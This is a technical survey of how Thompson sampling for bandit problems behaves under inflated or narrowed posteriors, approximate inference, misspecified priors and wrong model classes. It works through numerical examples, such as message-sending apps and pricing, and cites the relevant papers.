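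After many trips on the second route, the algorithm estimates that about nine segments will be clear. It has no data on the first route, where the uniform priors give an average of five clear segments with a standard deviation of 0.91. The probability that the ten draws for the first route add up to nine or more is 1/10!, or about 1 in 3.6 million. In simulations with 14 segments, the algorithm took more than 50,000 rounds to try the better route in over 10% of runs. In many other runs it tried that route almost immediately, so the regret varied greatly from run to run.

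Forcing the algorithm to try each route a few times at the start doesn't solve the problem in general. Zhang and Combes prove that for any fixed number of forced trials, regret still grows exponentially with the number of segments if the gap between the routes is small enough. In their simulations, confidence-bound algorithms had regret several orders of magnitude lower on such problems.

Independent uniform priors on ten segments combine into a strong belief that no route is nearly always clear. If a city's roads tend to be good or bad together, this belief is wrong, and a prior that links the segments would let good trips on one route raise the estimate for the other. As in Zhang's example, the true environment is very unlikely under the algorithm's prior.

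Confidence-bound rules can fall into the same kind of trap if their margins are too small. In an example from *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues, 2026), the actions form a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±½), and the true weights are (¼, 1). The best action is (0, ½), with an expected reward of ½, while (1, 0) has an expected reward of ¼. The rule starts with a horizontal corner because these actions are longer and so have a larger margin. Their rewards don't depend on the second weight, so the rule learns nothing about it and can keep taking horizontal corners. With a noise standard deviation of ⅛ and a margin of at most 3/16 of a standard deviation (in units where the noise variance is 1), at least 49% of runs never take the best action and have a regret of ¼ in every round. This kind of trap can't occur when the action set is smooth and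 strongly convex, the case in which Abeille and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling needs no inflation.

Thompson sampling with a normal posterior never gets stuck permanently like this, because every draw has some chance of being large enough. Its regret in Hamidi and Bayati's examples is therefore linear only for a limited time, but with enough weights this time exceeds any realistic horizon.

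### Inflating the posterior only when necessary

Always inflating the posterior by √d protects against these traps but causes too much exploration in ordinary problems. Hamidi and Bayati therefore looked for conditions under which a much smaller factor is enough.

Their main condition is that the best action varies enough to rarely line up with any particular direction. Even a biased error then has only a small component along the best action. The condition is plausible when each user brings a different context, but it fails in the traps above, where the best action is the same in every round.

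The second condition concerns the shape of the posterior. Suppose the posterior variance is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in the other 99. The error in the first direction could be as large as 10. If the best action has length 1, its component in that direction is typically about 0.1, so its estimated reward could be too low by 1. But the action's sampled reward has a standard deviation of only about 0.14, because most of the action lies in directions with little uncertainty. A draw would have to exceed its mean by about seven standard deviations to make up for the underestimate.

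Hamidi and Bayati measure this with a *thinness coefficient*,

ψ = √(d × largest variance in any direction / sum of the variances in all d directions).

ψ is 1 if the posterior is equally wide in all directions, and it is 7.1 in this example. The algorithm can compute ψ in every round. TS-AI (for "adaptive inflation") multiplies the standard deviations by a constant when ψ is below a threshold, and by the full factor of order √d when it is above. If the two conditions hold and ψ rarely exceeds the threshold, the regret is Õ(d√T), which matches that of the confidence-bound rules.

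TS-AI was tested on a problem with 50 weights and 100 random actions per round, with a constant of 5 and a threshold of 2. The thinness coefficient stayed close to 1 in later rounds, and TS-AI's regret was closer to that of unmodified Thompson sampling than to that of the fully inflated version. On the two trap problems, unmodified Thompson sampling did badly, while TS-AI nearly matched or outperformed the fully inflated version.

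The proof doesn't cover a constant as small as 5. For 100 random actions and 10,000 rounds, the paper's formula for how strongly the best action can line up with a given direction gives a value of about 17. The theorem requires an inflation factor at least that large, but with 50 weights, √d is only about 7. In theory, the method therefore improves on full inflation only when there are many more weights.

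The thinness coefficient also cannot detect a trap in which the posterior is round. In the example with 100 weights, the variance is ½ in every direction, so ψ is 1 and TS-AI would use the smaller factor. A factor of 5 is enough in this example because the algorithm then takes A in about one round in five. With 10,000 weights and the same factor, the probability of taking A would again be about 2 in 10¹⁹.

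Luo and Bayati's method uses the full shape of the confidence region rather than a single number. It compares the uncertainty about the reward of any action that might be best with the uncertainty about the actions the algorithm might take. If the first is much larger, the algorithm may be repeating an action that gives it little information, and the method corrects it. The corrected versions of Thompson sampling and the greedy algorithm have the best possible regret rate up to logarithmic factors. In the example with 100 weights, the zero action's reward has no uncertainty, but A could still be the best action. The ratio of the two uncertainties is therefore infinite, and the check would detect the trap in the first round.

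## What happens when the posterior is made wider or narrower

The traps in the last section needed many weights or an unusual set of actions. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) changes only the width of the sampling distribution in a small problem with two actions and no contexts. Rewards are normal, with means of 0.6 for the first action and 0.5 for the second and a standard deviation of 0.2 for both. The prior wrongly favors the second action, with means of 0.1 and 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each.

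In one experiment, Thompson sampling was run 1,000 times for 100 rounds with the exact posterior, then with its standard deviations multiplied by 4.5, and then with them multiplied by 0.3. Both changes increased regret, for different reasons.

The narrow version tends to stay with the second action, which is worse. After several trials of that action, its estimated reward is about 0.5, while the first action still has its prior mean of 0.1 and standard deviation of 0.5. With the exact posterior, the algorithm takes the first action with probability Φ(−0.4/0.5) = 0.21, so it usually tries that action within a few rounds. The narrow version reduces the standard deviation to 0.15, and the probability falls to Φ(−0.4/0.15) = 0.004. At that rate, the algorithm takes about 260 rounds on average to try the first action, and the runs lasted only 100.

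The wide version tries both actions almost immediately but is slow to stop choosing the worse one. After 50 trials of each action, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of 0.04. Sampling from the exact posterior then chooses the worse action with probability of about Φ(−0.1/0.04) = 0.006, compared with Φ(−0.1/0.18) = 0.29 for the wide version.

Phan and colleagues confirmed this by letting one rule collect the data while another made the choices. The wide version's regret hardly changed when it used data collected by exact Thompson sampling, and exact sampling did as well with the wide version's data as with its own. So the wide version collects enough information but chooses badly. The narrow version had much lower regret with data from exact sampling, while exact sampling did almost as badly as the narrow version when it used the narrow version's data.

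Over longer horizons, a posterior that stays 4.5 times too wide needs about 20 (4.5²) times as many trials to become as decisive as the exact posterior, so its regret eventually settles at about 20 times as much. The narrow version's regret varies much more from run to run. Suppose the algorithm has tried an action once, and this action is very slightly better than another whose mean reward is already known. Ignoring the prior, the chance of a second trial under the exact posterior falls to 1 in 10,000 per round only if the first reward was 3.7 standard deviations too low, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. With the narrow version, a reward 1.1 standard deviations too low is enough, and this has a probability of 13%. The probability that the narrow version's chance of a second trial falls to one in a million per round is still 8%, so its average regret grows almost in proportion to the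 horizon.

A wider posterior can also make confidence intervals computed from the collected data more reliable, a benefit that regret doesn't measure. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) reports simulations in which unmodified Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, but the intervals were unreliable when several actions were equally good. Inflating the variance increased regret and brought the intervals' coverage much closer to the stated level.

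### Alpha-divergence

To prove something about approximations in general, Phan and colleagues needed a measure of how far the sampling distribution Q is from the exact posterior P. They used the *α-divergence*, which is

D_α(P, Q) = (1 − ∫ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α) dx) / (α(1 − α)),

where p and q are the densities. (This α is unrelated to the power in the α-posteriors of the earlier proofs.) The divergence is zero if P and Q are the same. At α = 0 and α = 1 the formula becomes 0/0, but it has a limit in both cases, and the limits are the two Kullback–Leibler divergences. At α = 1 it is the average of log(p/q) over draws from P, and at α = 0 it is the average of log(q/p) over draws from Q.

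The choice of α determines which mistakes count most. When α is 1 or more, the error is large if Q almost rules out models that are plausible under P. When α is 0 or less, it is large if Q often produces models that are implausible under P. The two altered versions in the experiment have the following errors, which stay the same however much data the algorithm has:

| Posterior standard deviations | Error at α = 1 | Error at α = 0 |
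| --- | --- | --- |
| multiplied by 4.5 | 2.1 | 16.2 |
| multiplied by 0.3 | 7.7 | 1.5 |

Each version therefore looks fairly accurate on one measure and very inaccurate on the other, and standard approximation methods usually control only one of these measures. Variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior, usually minimizes the error at α = 0, so it tends to produce distributions that are too narrow. Expectation propagation instead works with the error at α = 1.

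### How a small error leads to linear regret

Phan and colleagues prove that a limit on one α-divergence doesn't guarantee sublinear regret, however small the limit is. They construct approximations that stay within the limit in every round and still lose a constant amount of reward on average.

For α above 0, the construction moves a fixed share of probability from models in which the better action is best to models in which the worse one is. Suppose the app has two messages whose success rates differ by 0.1, and the allowed error at α = 1 is 0.1. The approximation can then move 9.5% of the probability, because −ln(1 − 0.095) = 0.1. The app sends the worse message in at least 9.5% of rounds, even when the exact posterior is almost certain which message is better. It loses at least 95 walks in 10,000 rounds and 9,500 in a million. Regret grows linearly, as it does for epsilon-greedy with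 a fixed ε. It would still grow linearly if the app used the approximation in only a tenth of the rounds and sent the best message in the rest.

For α below 1, a different construction makes the algorithm stop learning. Suppose message A is message B plus a line about the weather. The success rate of B and the effect of the extra line are both unknown. The prior treats them as independent and gives a 90% probability that the line does harm. If the approximation discards every model in which the line helps, its error at α = 0 is ln(1/0.9), again about 0.1.

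With this approximation the app always sends B. It learns how well B works but not whether the extra line would help, so the posterior probability that the line does harm stays at 90% and the error stays at 0.1. If A is in fact better by 0.1, the app loses 1,000 walks in 10,000 rounds. This construction depends on the prior in a way that the other one doesn't. If the prior gave the extra line an even chance of helping, discarding the models in which it helps would create an error of ln 2 = 0.69, and a limit of 0.1 would rule out the approximation.

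The theorems concern specially built distributions, so they don't imply that rescaling a normal posterior leads to linear regret. In the two-action experiment, the distribution with 4.5 times the correct width still narrows as data accumulate, and its regret grows logarithmically. The theorems do imply that a developer who knows only that an approximation is within 0.1 of the posterior at α = 1 cannot conclude that the average loss per round will go to zero.

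### Forced exploration

A few random actions can prevent the failure in which the algorithm stops learning. The algorithm of Phan and colleagues takes a uniformly random action with probability pₜ in round t and otherwise samples from the approximate posterior. The probability must shrink to zero, so that the random actions don't add linear regret, but its sum over all rounds must be infinite, so that the algorithm tries every action infinitely often. A probability of 1/t meets both conditions. With this probability, the algorithm takes on average about 10 random actions in 10,000 rounds and 14 in a million.

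This algorithm has sublinear regret if the error at some α of 0 or less stays below a constant, even a very large one. The random actions make the exact posterior concentrate on the best action, and the error limit then makes the approximation concentrate on it too. Suppose the limit is 1 at α = 0. The app can then send a message 10% of the time only if the posterior probability that this message is best is at least about two in a million. Once the data push that probability lower, the app has to send the message less often.

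At α = 1, moving 9.5% of the probability to the worse action adds at most 0.1 to the error, however certain the posterior is. Random actions therefore don't help, because the posterior is already based on enough data.

In the simulations, forced exploration lowered the regret of the narrow version and made no useful difference to the wide one. Phan and colleagues also tested two practical approximations on a problem with 50 actions and a correlated prior, over 3,000 rounds. One was ensemble sampling, which maintains a few separately fitted models (five here) and picks one at random in each round. The other was mean-field variational inference, which ignores correlations between parameters. Forced exploration lowered the regret of both. Its probability was 50/t (capped at 1), which gives about 250 random actions, or one in twelve.

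The two-weight example shows why the mean-field method explores too little. After two observations, the inverse covariance was [3 1; 1 2], and the exact variances were 0.4 and 0.6. The mean-field approximation keeps only the diagonal of the inverse covariance, which gives smaller variances of 1/3 and 1/2.

The theorem shows only that average regret per round goes to zero. It doesn't give a rate or cover contexts. Ten random messages in 10,000 rounds can show which of two messages is better when all users are alike, but they would reveal little if the app described users by twenty yes-or-no features and every kind of user had a separate success rate.

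### Limiting the error in both directions

The two constructions exploit opposite weaknesses, so a natural remedy is to limit two divergences at once, one with α above 1 and the other with α below 0. Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022) proved in *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* that this restores logarithmic regret, but for a different algorithm. Instead of drawing a model, it takes the action with the highest posterior quantile in each round, as a confidence-bound rule would. Their proof covers yes-or-no rewards without contexts.

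The usual quantile in round t is 1 − 1/t, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Approximation error shifts this quantile, so the modified algorithm uses a higher one. If the two divergences have α = 2 and α = −1, it uses 1 − 1/t², which is 99.99% in round 100 instead of 99%. The leading term in the bound on the number of wrong choices is then four times as large as with exact inference. The size of the allowed error affects only the smaller terms.

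The same approach works for Thompson sampling with linear rewards. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2024) uses an exact sampling distribution that is already inflated as the fixed-environment proofs require. If two divergences stay bounded, regret is still Õ(d^1.5 √T), with larger constants. If only one does, regret can again be linear.

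A normal distribution with the right center but a width that is wrong by a constant factor satisfies both limits, for values of α close enough to 1 and 0. But the constants in the regret bound can be enormous. Suppose there are two weights and the approximation multiplies the inflated standard deviations by 0.3. In the worst case, a draw from the exact distribution is optimistic with probability 0.16. For the narrow version, the true probability is Φ(−1/0.3) = 0.0004, but the theorem's formula guarantees only about 2 in 10¹⁹, and the regret bound is proportional to the inverse of this number. The guaranteed probability also shrinks exponentially as the number of weights grows, because a fixed error in the width of every direction adds up to a larger divergence. The theorem therefore describes how regret grows with T, but gives very little information about how much reward a given approximation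 loses.

The paper's simulations are more encouraging. With 5 to 20 weights and 10 random actions per round, Thompson sampling had about the same regret with a diagonal calculation, which needs less computation, as with the full one. But these results average only 10 runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and the actions were drawn afresh every round, so a bad approximation had little chance to cut off the supply of data.

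### Letting the error shrink

Sampling methods based on simulation can avoid the problem by becoming more accurate as the data accumulate. Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms*, calculate how fast the error must fall. In their example, two actions have mean rewards of 1 and 0. The approximation for the worse action is exact, except that in round t it returns 2 with probability at least t^(−β). When it does, the algorithm almost certainly chooses the worse action, so the regret is at least of order T^(1−β). Over 10,000 rounds, these mistakes add up to at least about 200 if β = ½ and 10 if β = 1. The error must therefore fall about as fast as 1/t for the regret to be logarithmic.

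Langevin algorithms produce approximate posterior draws by taking small, noisy steps, as Huix and colleagues did with the Feel-Good bonus. The posterior changes after each reward, and restarting the algorithm each time would take more and more steps as the data grow. Mazumdar and colleagues instead start from the last draw and make the steps smaller as trials accumulate. Because one more observation changes the posterior only slightly, a fixed number of steps, each using a fixed amount of data, is enough in every round.

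One proof establishes logarithmic regret for bandits without contexts, where the reward distributions are well behaved and each action has its own parameters. The algorithm still has to widen the posterior so that optimistic draws remain likely. In the proof, the inflation factor is 2.8 with one parameter per action and grows with the square root of the number of parameters, even if sampling is exact.

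Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) extend the method to contextual bandits in *Langevin Monte Carlo for Contextual Bandits*. For linear rewards, their regret bound matches the best ones for Thompson sampling. Their algorithm doesn't need a normal approximation of the posterior, so it also applies to reward models for which that approximation would be poor, but the proof covers only linear rewards.

A more recent version, *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), takes one noisy step for each new reward and then discards the reward. It averages each step into a running estimate, with weights that shrink as trials accumulate, and explores by adding normal noise around that estimate. Its regret is Õ(√(KT)) without contexts. The method no longer tracks the exact posterior and needs only an estimate that converges to the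 truth and a spread that shrinks at the right rate.

### When fresh contexts supply the exploration

When a narrow distribution fails, it is because the algorithm's choices determine what data it gets. If every choice provided about the same information, a narrow distribution would do no harm and any extra width would be wasted. *Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits* (Singhvi, Zou and Bhattacharjee, 2026) calculates the exact regret for a contextual problem of this kind, whereas most theorems give only upper bounds.

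In each round, K new actions arrive, with features drawn independently from a normal distribution. The reward is a linear function of the chosen action's features, with d weights, plus normal noise. The weights are drawn from the prior that the algorithm uses. The number of rounds is proportional to d, and the results are exact in the limit as both grow.

In this problem, every policy learns at the same rate to leading order, because choosing one of a few random vectors hardly changes the distribution of the chosen vector. Suppose there are 100 features, each with variance 1, and 10 actions. A feature vector then has a squared length of about 100. For any selection rule, we can pair the chosen vector with a purely random one so that their squared distance averages at most 2 ln 10 ≈ 4.6. The average posterior variance after a given number of rounds is therefore almost the same for greedy,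 Thompson sampling, random choice and a policy designed to learn as fast as possible.

Since exploring gains nothing, the best policy is the greedy one, which maximizes the expected reward of the current round. Singhvi and colleagues prove that the greedy policy attains the lowest possible Bayesian regret to leading order, even compared with policies that know the horizon.

With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the posterior mean after d rounds has a correlation of 0.62 with the true weights. A posterior draw has a correlation of 0.62² = 0.38 with them, because the draw is related to the true weights only through the posterior mean. An algorithm that scores actions with a vector whose correlation with the true weights is c gets a fraction c of the reward it would get if it knew them. Random choice gets zero reward on average. In that round, greedy selection therefore has 1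 − 0.62 = 0.38 times the regret of random choice, and Thompson sampling has 1 − 0.38 = 0.62 times.

The formulas give the following results for other widths. Singhvi and colleagues multiply the covariance, so doubling the standard deviation means a multiplier of 4 in their notation.

| Posterior standard deviations | Regret in round d | Total regret up to round d | Regret in round 10d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
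| multiplied by 0 (greedy) | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| halved | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| unchanged (Thompson sampling) | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| doubled | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| Random choice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Regret rises steadily with the width of the posterior. Total regret differs only modestly between the algorithms over the first d rounds, when the weights are still poorly estimated, and the relative differences grow later. In the long run, multiplying the posterior standard deviations by c makes the regret 1 + c² times that of greedy, which is a factor of 2 for Thompson sampling (c = 1) and 5 with doubled standard deviations (c = 2). If the rewards have no noise, the total regret of Thompson sampling is only 1.5 times that of greedy, because both algorithms can determine the weights exactly after d rounds and have no regret from then on.

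The posterior inflation used in the fixed-environment proofs would greatly increase regret here. With 100 weights, a factor of √d is 10. With that factor, the same formulas give a regret of 0.95 in round 100, barely better than random choice, and 0.73 in round 1,000, when the greedy policy's regret is 0.05.

Earlier theorems had shown that varied contexts can replace deliberate exploration, although without exact constants. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) proves that the greedy algorithm is asymptotically optimal for two actions with linear rewards, under a condition called *covariate diversity*. Roughly, however a linear rule divides the users into two groups, the users in each group must still vary in every direction of the feature space.

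For example, suppose that users have one feature, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, and that a message's effect is proportional to it. If the app estimates that A has the larger coefficient, it sends A to users with positive values and B to those with negative values. If it estimates that B has the larger coefficient, it does the reverse. Either way, each message keeps going to about half the users, so the app gets the data it needs to correct a wrong estimate.

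The condition fails if one message can be better than the other for everyone. A linear model usually allows for this with a constant term, and a low estimate of A's constant term could lead the app to send B to all users and learn nothing more about A. For such cases, *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* proposes Greedy-First, which starts greedily, tests whether the data are varied enough, and switches to a standard exploring algorithm if not. In the paper's simulations, Greedy-First had lower regret than standard bandit algorithms even without covariate diversity, and was competitive with the greedy algorithm when the condition held.

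Singhvi and colleagues cite several related results. In 2018, Kannan and colleagues proved guarantees for the greedy algorithm when contexts include some random variation. In 2024, Kim and Oh obtained polylogarithmic regret under conditions on how the contexts are spread. Raghavan and colleagues showed in 2023 that, in a similar setting, a greedy algorithm that updates in batches does nearly as well as any other algorithm.

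The exact calculation assumes that every round brings a new set of actions with independent features, so no action is uninformative. Real platforms rarely work this way. Under these conditions, the zero vector that trapped Thompson sampling in the example with 100 weights could not be available in every round. An app with a fixed list of messages also violates the conditions, unless the relevant features change with each user. If some combinations of features are rare or many features are correlated, a policy can learn faster by choosing actions that vary in the directions it has explored least.

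The prior must also be right, and the theorem bounds regret averaged over that prior, not regret for any particular set of weights. It concerns the average uncertainty over all d directions, but in Hamidi and Bayati's traps the error in a single direction caused nearly all the regret. The theorem also doesn't cover horizons that grow faster than the number of weights, and an app with 10 weights and 10,000 rounds has 1,000 rounds per weight.

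## Wrong priors and wrong models

Thompson sampling can perform poorly even if it computes the posterior exactly, because the prior may give the true model too little probability or the set of candidate models may not contain it. The linear traps with a wrong noise variance or prior variance are examples.

In *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, Bubeck and Liu (2013) prove that with K actions and T rounds, the Bayesian regret is at most 14√(KT) for any prior, as long as the environments are drawn from it. But an environment with prior probability p contributes only p times its own regret to this average, so the bound only guarantees that its own regret is at most 14√(KT)/p. For two actions, 10,000 rounds and p = 0.01, that is about 198,000, or twenty times the largest possible regret.

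Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, derived how worst-case regret depends on p, the prior probability of the true model, for two actions and two candidate models. Regret is of order √(T/p) if p is small and √((1 − p)T) if p is close to 1. With T = 10,000, √(T/p) is 141 for p = 0.5 and 1,000 for p = 0.01, while √((1 − p)T) is 10 for p = 0.99.

In the hard case for a poor prior, message B is known to work half the time. Message A's success rate is ½ + Δ under the true model and ½ − Δ under the other. As in the trap that motivated the Feel-Good bonus, the app learns only when it tries A, and it tries A only when it draws the true model. At first that happens in a fraction p of rounds. Ignoring constants, the app needs about 1/Δ² trials of A, which take 1/(pΔ²) rounds. It loses Δ in nearly every round, so the total loss is 1/(pΔ), but it cannot exceed ΔT. The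 two limits are equal at Δ = 1/√(pT), which gives a loss of √(T/p). With p = 0.01 and T = 10,000, this worst gap is 0.1 and the loss is about 1,000. A gap of 0.3 would reduce the loss to about 330.

For p = 0.01, Liu and Li's proof uses a gap of 0.035, so the regret cannot exceed 354, but the proof guarantees only that it is at least about 4. The result shows how the regret grows as p falls, but doesn't give a good estimate of how large the regret is.

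The proof uses the fact that, in the true environment, the expected inverse of the true model's posterior probability never changes. Suppose p = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1. After one trial of A, a success (60% likely) raises the probability to 1.5%, and a failure lowers it to 0.67%. The inverse goes from 100 to either 67 or 149.5, so its expected value is still 0.6 × 67 + 0.4 × 149.5 = 100. In most runs the inverse eventually falls to about 1, but in a few unlucky runs it climbs into the thousands, which keeps the average at 100. In those unlucky runs, the app goes thousands of rounds before its next trial of A.

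### The distance between two priors

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare whole priors instead of the probability of one model. The environments come from one prior and the algorithm uses another. The distance between the two is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event (the *total variation distance*). If mean rewards span a range of B, a wrong prior changes the expected total reward over H rounds by at most

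2 × H² × B × distance.

The factor H² appears because errors in one round can affect later rounds. Thompson sampling acts on a single draw from the posterior, so a small change in the posterior changes the current action with only a small probability. But this can happen in any of the H rounds, and each changed action can alter the data used to choose all later actions. A variant that draws k models and takes the action with the highest prediction among them can be k times as sensitive to changes in the posterior.

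The algorithm can never lose more than B per round, or BH in total, so the bound is vacuous once the distance reaches 1/(2H). That threshold is 0.05 for ten rounds and 0.00005 for 10,000. If an action's success rate is equally likely to be 3/4 or 1/4, but the prior gives the higher rate a 40% chance, the distance is 0.1 and the bound is vacuous for five or more rounds.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no better bound of this form is possible for worst-case priors, up to constants. They focus on short horizons, such as a news site that can show a new visitor only a few articles. The usual argument that any prior with some probability on the truth will work in the long run doesn't help here, because the visitor leaves long before then. But the site can estimate the prior from its many earlier visitors. The bound also holds for contextual bandits, although estimating the prior may be much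 harder there.

### A risky action that the algorithm never tries

*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* gives an example of how long a wrong prior can matter. A safe action succeeds half the time, and the prior gives a risky action only a 1/T² chance of being better. Suppose the risky action is in reality equally likely to succeed 3/4 or 1/4 of the time. Over T = 1,000 rounds, the chance that the algorithm ever tries it is about one in a thousand.

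Since the risky action is better in half of all environments, the average loss is 0.125 per round, or 125 over 1,000 rounds. With T = 10,000 and the prior probability adjusted to match, the total is 1,250, so the loss per round does not fall as T grows.

With full feedback, the same prior would do little harm. Each success of the risky action multiplies the odds that it is good by three, and each failure divides them by three. If the action is good and the algorithm could see its result in every round, it would need about 25 rounds on average to overcome odds of a million to one. Under bandit feedback, it needs a million rounds on average just to see the first result.

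This is consistent with the sublinear regret bounds for a fixed environment. Those bounds keep the prior and the environment fixed as the horizon grows, so the algorithm eventually tries the risky action. In the example, the prior probability shrinks as the horizon grows, so at every horizon the run is likely to end before the algorithm tries that action.

The same paper proves an upper bound that depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the priors. For rewards between 0 and 1 and independent actions, the regret per round is at most

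√(K log K / (2T)) + √(K × divergence / 2),

where the divergence is an average per action. The second term doesn't shrink with T, but it doesn't grow either, whereas Simchowitz and colleagues' bound on the loss per round grows in proportion to the horizon. If the prior puts the risky action's chance of being good at 40% instead of 50%, the second term is 0.10 at any horizon. This is still far too pessimistic, because an algorithm with that prior would try the risky action in the first few rounds and soon learn its quality. With a prior probability of 1/T² and T = 1,000, the second term is about 1.8, which is no guarantee at all.

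Ruling out actions in advance is also the main benefit of an informative prior. If the prior is right and gives an action less than a 1/T chance of being best, Thompson sampling takes that action less than once on average over T rounds. Suppose a site has 1,000 articles and 10,000 visitors, and a prior based on the headlines gives only 20 articles more than a 1/T chance of being best. The paper's bound on total regret is then about 1,800, compared with 5,900 if the prior cannot rule out any articles. If one of the other 980 is in fact the best, Thompson sampling will probably never identify it.

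### Generating the missing outcomes

Few people could write down a prior over how visitors respond to headlines. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the prior with a sequence model trained on past tasks, such as previous days of news. The model predicts the next outcome from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word.

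Picture a table with a row for each of the day's 500 visitors and a column for each of ten articles. Each entry records whether that visitor would click on that article. After 100 visitors, the site has seen 100 of the 5,000 entries. For the next visitor, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws features for the visitors who haven't arrived yet.
2. It goes through the missing entries in turn, drawing a click or no click from the sequence model's prediction and adding the result to the model's input before the next prediction.
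3. It fits a policy, such as a decision tree, to the completed table.
4. It shows the article that this policy picks for the current visitor, and discards the generated entries.

If the sequence model is right, the completed table is a draw from the posterior over possible tables. The fitted policy is then a draw from the posterior over best-fitting policies, so the method is Thompson sampling without explicit parameters. The policy class doesn't have to contain the true best policy, because regret is measured against the policy that the same procedure would fit to the true table.

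The regret bound again includes a per-round penalty for model error that doesn't shrink with T. The penalty is √(2 × excess loss), where the excess loss is the sequence model's log loss over the whole table minus that of the best possible predictions. Keeping the penalty to 0.1 requires an excess loss of at most 0.005, an average of one millionth per entry in a table of 5,000. The theorem justifies training for low prediction loss, but no realistic model would meet that standard.

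In tests with 500 rounds and ten actions, averaged over 500 tasks, the method had much lower regret than LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling with an uninformative prior. One set of tasks was synthetic, and the other used real headlines from a Microsoft news dataset. Part of the advantage came from information in past tasks, which the two linear methods didn't have. The method also did better than greedy and epsilon-greedy selection with the same sequence model, so its exploration helped too. Because the training and test tasks came from the same source, the experiment measures the value of a nearly right prior rather than the harm from a wrong one.

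### When no candidate model is true

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies the long-run behavior of Thompson sampling with two actions and two candidate models, neither of which is true. Rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, so each observed reward supports, on average, the model whose prediction for the chosen action is closer to that action's true mean.

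In the *agreement* case, the same action is best under both models. Suppose one model predicts that message A adds 1 to a user's score and the other that it adds 0.5, while both predict that B adds nothing. The app always sends A. If the true effects are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, the app scores 0.2 less per round than it would by sending B, and it never collects the data on B that would reveal the mistake.

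If the models disagree, the outcome depends on which model each action's results support. Suppose that the "A-model" predicts an effect of 1 for A and 0 for B, and the "B-model" predicts the reverse:

| Case | True effects of A and B | Model supported by the results | Long-run behavior | Loss per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-confirming | 0.9 and 0.7 | The one that recommends the message sent | Always A or always B | 0 or 0.2 |
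| Uniform dominance | 0.7 and 0.3 | The A-model, whichever message the app sends | Always A | 0 |
| Self-defeating | 0.3 and 0.1 | The one that recommends the other message | Keeps switching | 0.07 |

In the self-confirming case, both messages work well, so the results of sending either one appear to support the model that recommends it. Which message the app ends up sending depends on chance in the early results.

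In the self-defeating case, both messages do worse than expected. Each trial of A lowers the log odds of the A-model by 0.2 on average, and each trial of B raises them by 0.4. These changes balance when the app sends A twice as often as B, so it sends the worse message a third of the time, however much data it collects. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports a similar result in simulations, where the average regret per round stayed constant over 50 runs with a wrong model.

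Uniform dominance avoids regret only if the surviving model recommends the better action. Suppose one model predicts effects of 0.6 for message A and 0.5 for message B, another predicts 0 and 1, and the true effects are 0.4 and 0.7. The first model's predictions are closer to the truth for both messages, so it survives. The app then sends A forever and incurs a regret of 0.3 per round.

Dai and colleagues apply the classification to a firm that sets prices while learning about demand. Suppose the firm assumes that demand at price p is either 12 − p or 8 − p. The best price is 6 under the high-demand model and 4 under the low-demand model. True demand is 15 − 2p, so customers are more sensitive to price than the firm assumes. At a price of 6, the firm sells 3 units on average, which is closer to the low-demand model's prediction of 2 than to the high-demand model's 6. This favors a price of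 4. At that price the firm sells 7 units on average, which is closer to the high-demand model's prediction of 8 than to the low-demand model's 4. The firm therefore switches back and forth, charging each price about half the time. Revenue averages 18 at the high price and 28 at the low one, so the firm earns about 5 less per period than if it always charged 4. A firm that overestimates price sensitivity cannot get into this cycle, but it can settle permanently on the worse price.

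These problems also affect greedy and epsilon-greedy selection. The direction in which each action's results shift the posterior depends on the models and the truth, so these methods differ from Thompson sampling only in how often they take each action.

With more candidate models, the posterior usually drops most of them. If the average pushes are random and symmetric, the chance that M models can all stay in balance is 2^(1−M), or 1 in 512 for ten models. A few models can still alternate indefinitely. The classification covers finite sets of models without contexts, so it doesn't show how a linear model with continuous weights behaves when the true rewards aren't linear.

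### Is a wide prior a safe default?

A common reply to worries about the prior is to make it wide, which has good support when rewards are linear with few weights. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) proves a Bayesian regret bound with two terms. Ignoring logarithmic factors, and for actions of length at most 1, the first term is a one-off amount of exploration regret of order d times the typical length of the weight vector, where d is the number of weights. This term grows with the width of the prior. The second is of order σd√T over T rounds, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and doesn't depend on the prior's width. With ten weights, σ = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the second term is about 1,000, while the first is about 32 if each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, and 316 if it is 10. Over 100 rounds, the second term is only 100, so the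 first would dominate under the wider prior.

This bound assumes that the weights are as large as the wide prior suggests. If they are smaller, the extra width still disappears quickly. With a noise variance of 1, a single observation of a weight leaves a posterior variance of 0.5 if the prior variance was 1, and 0.9999 if it was 10,000. After ten observations, the variances are 0.091 and 0.100. Inflating the posterior, by contrast, adds width that remains however much data there are.

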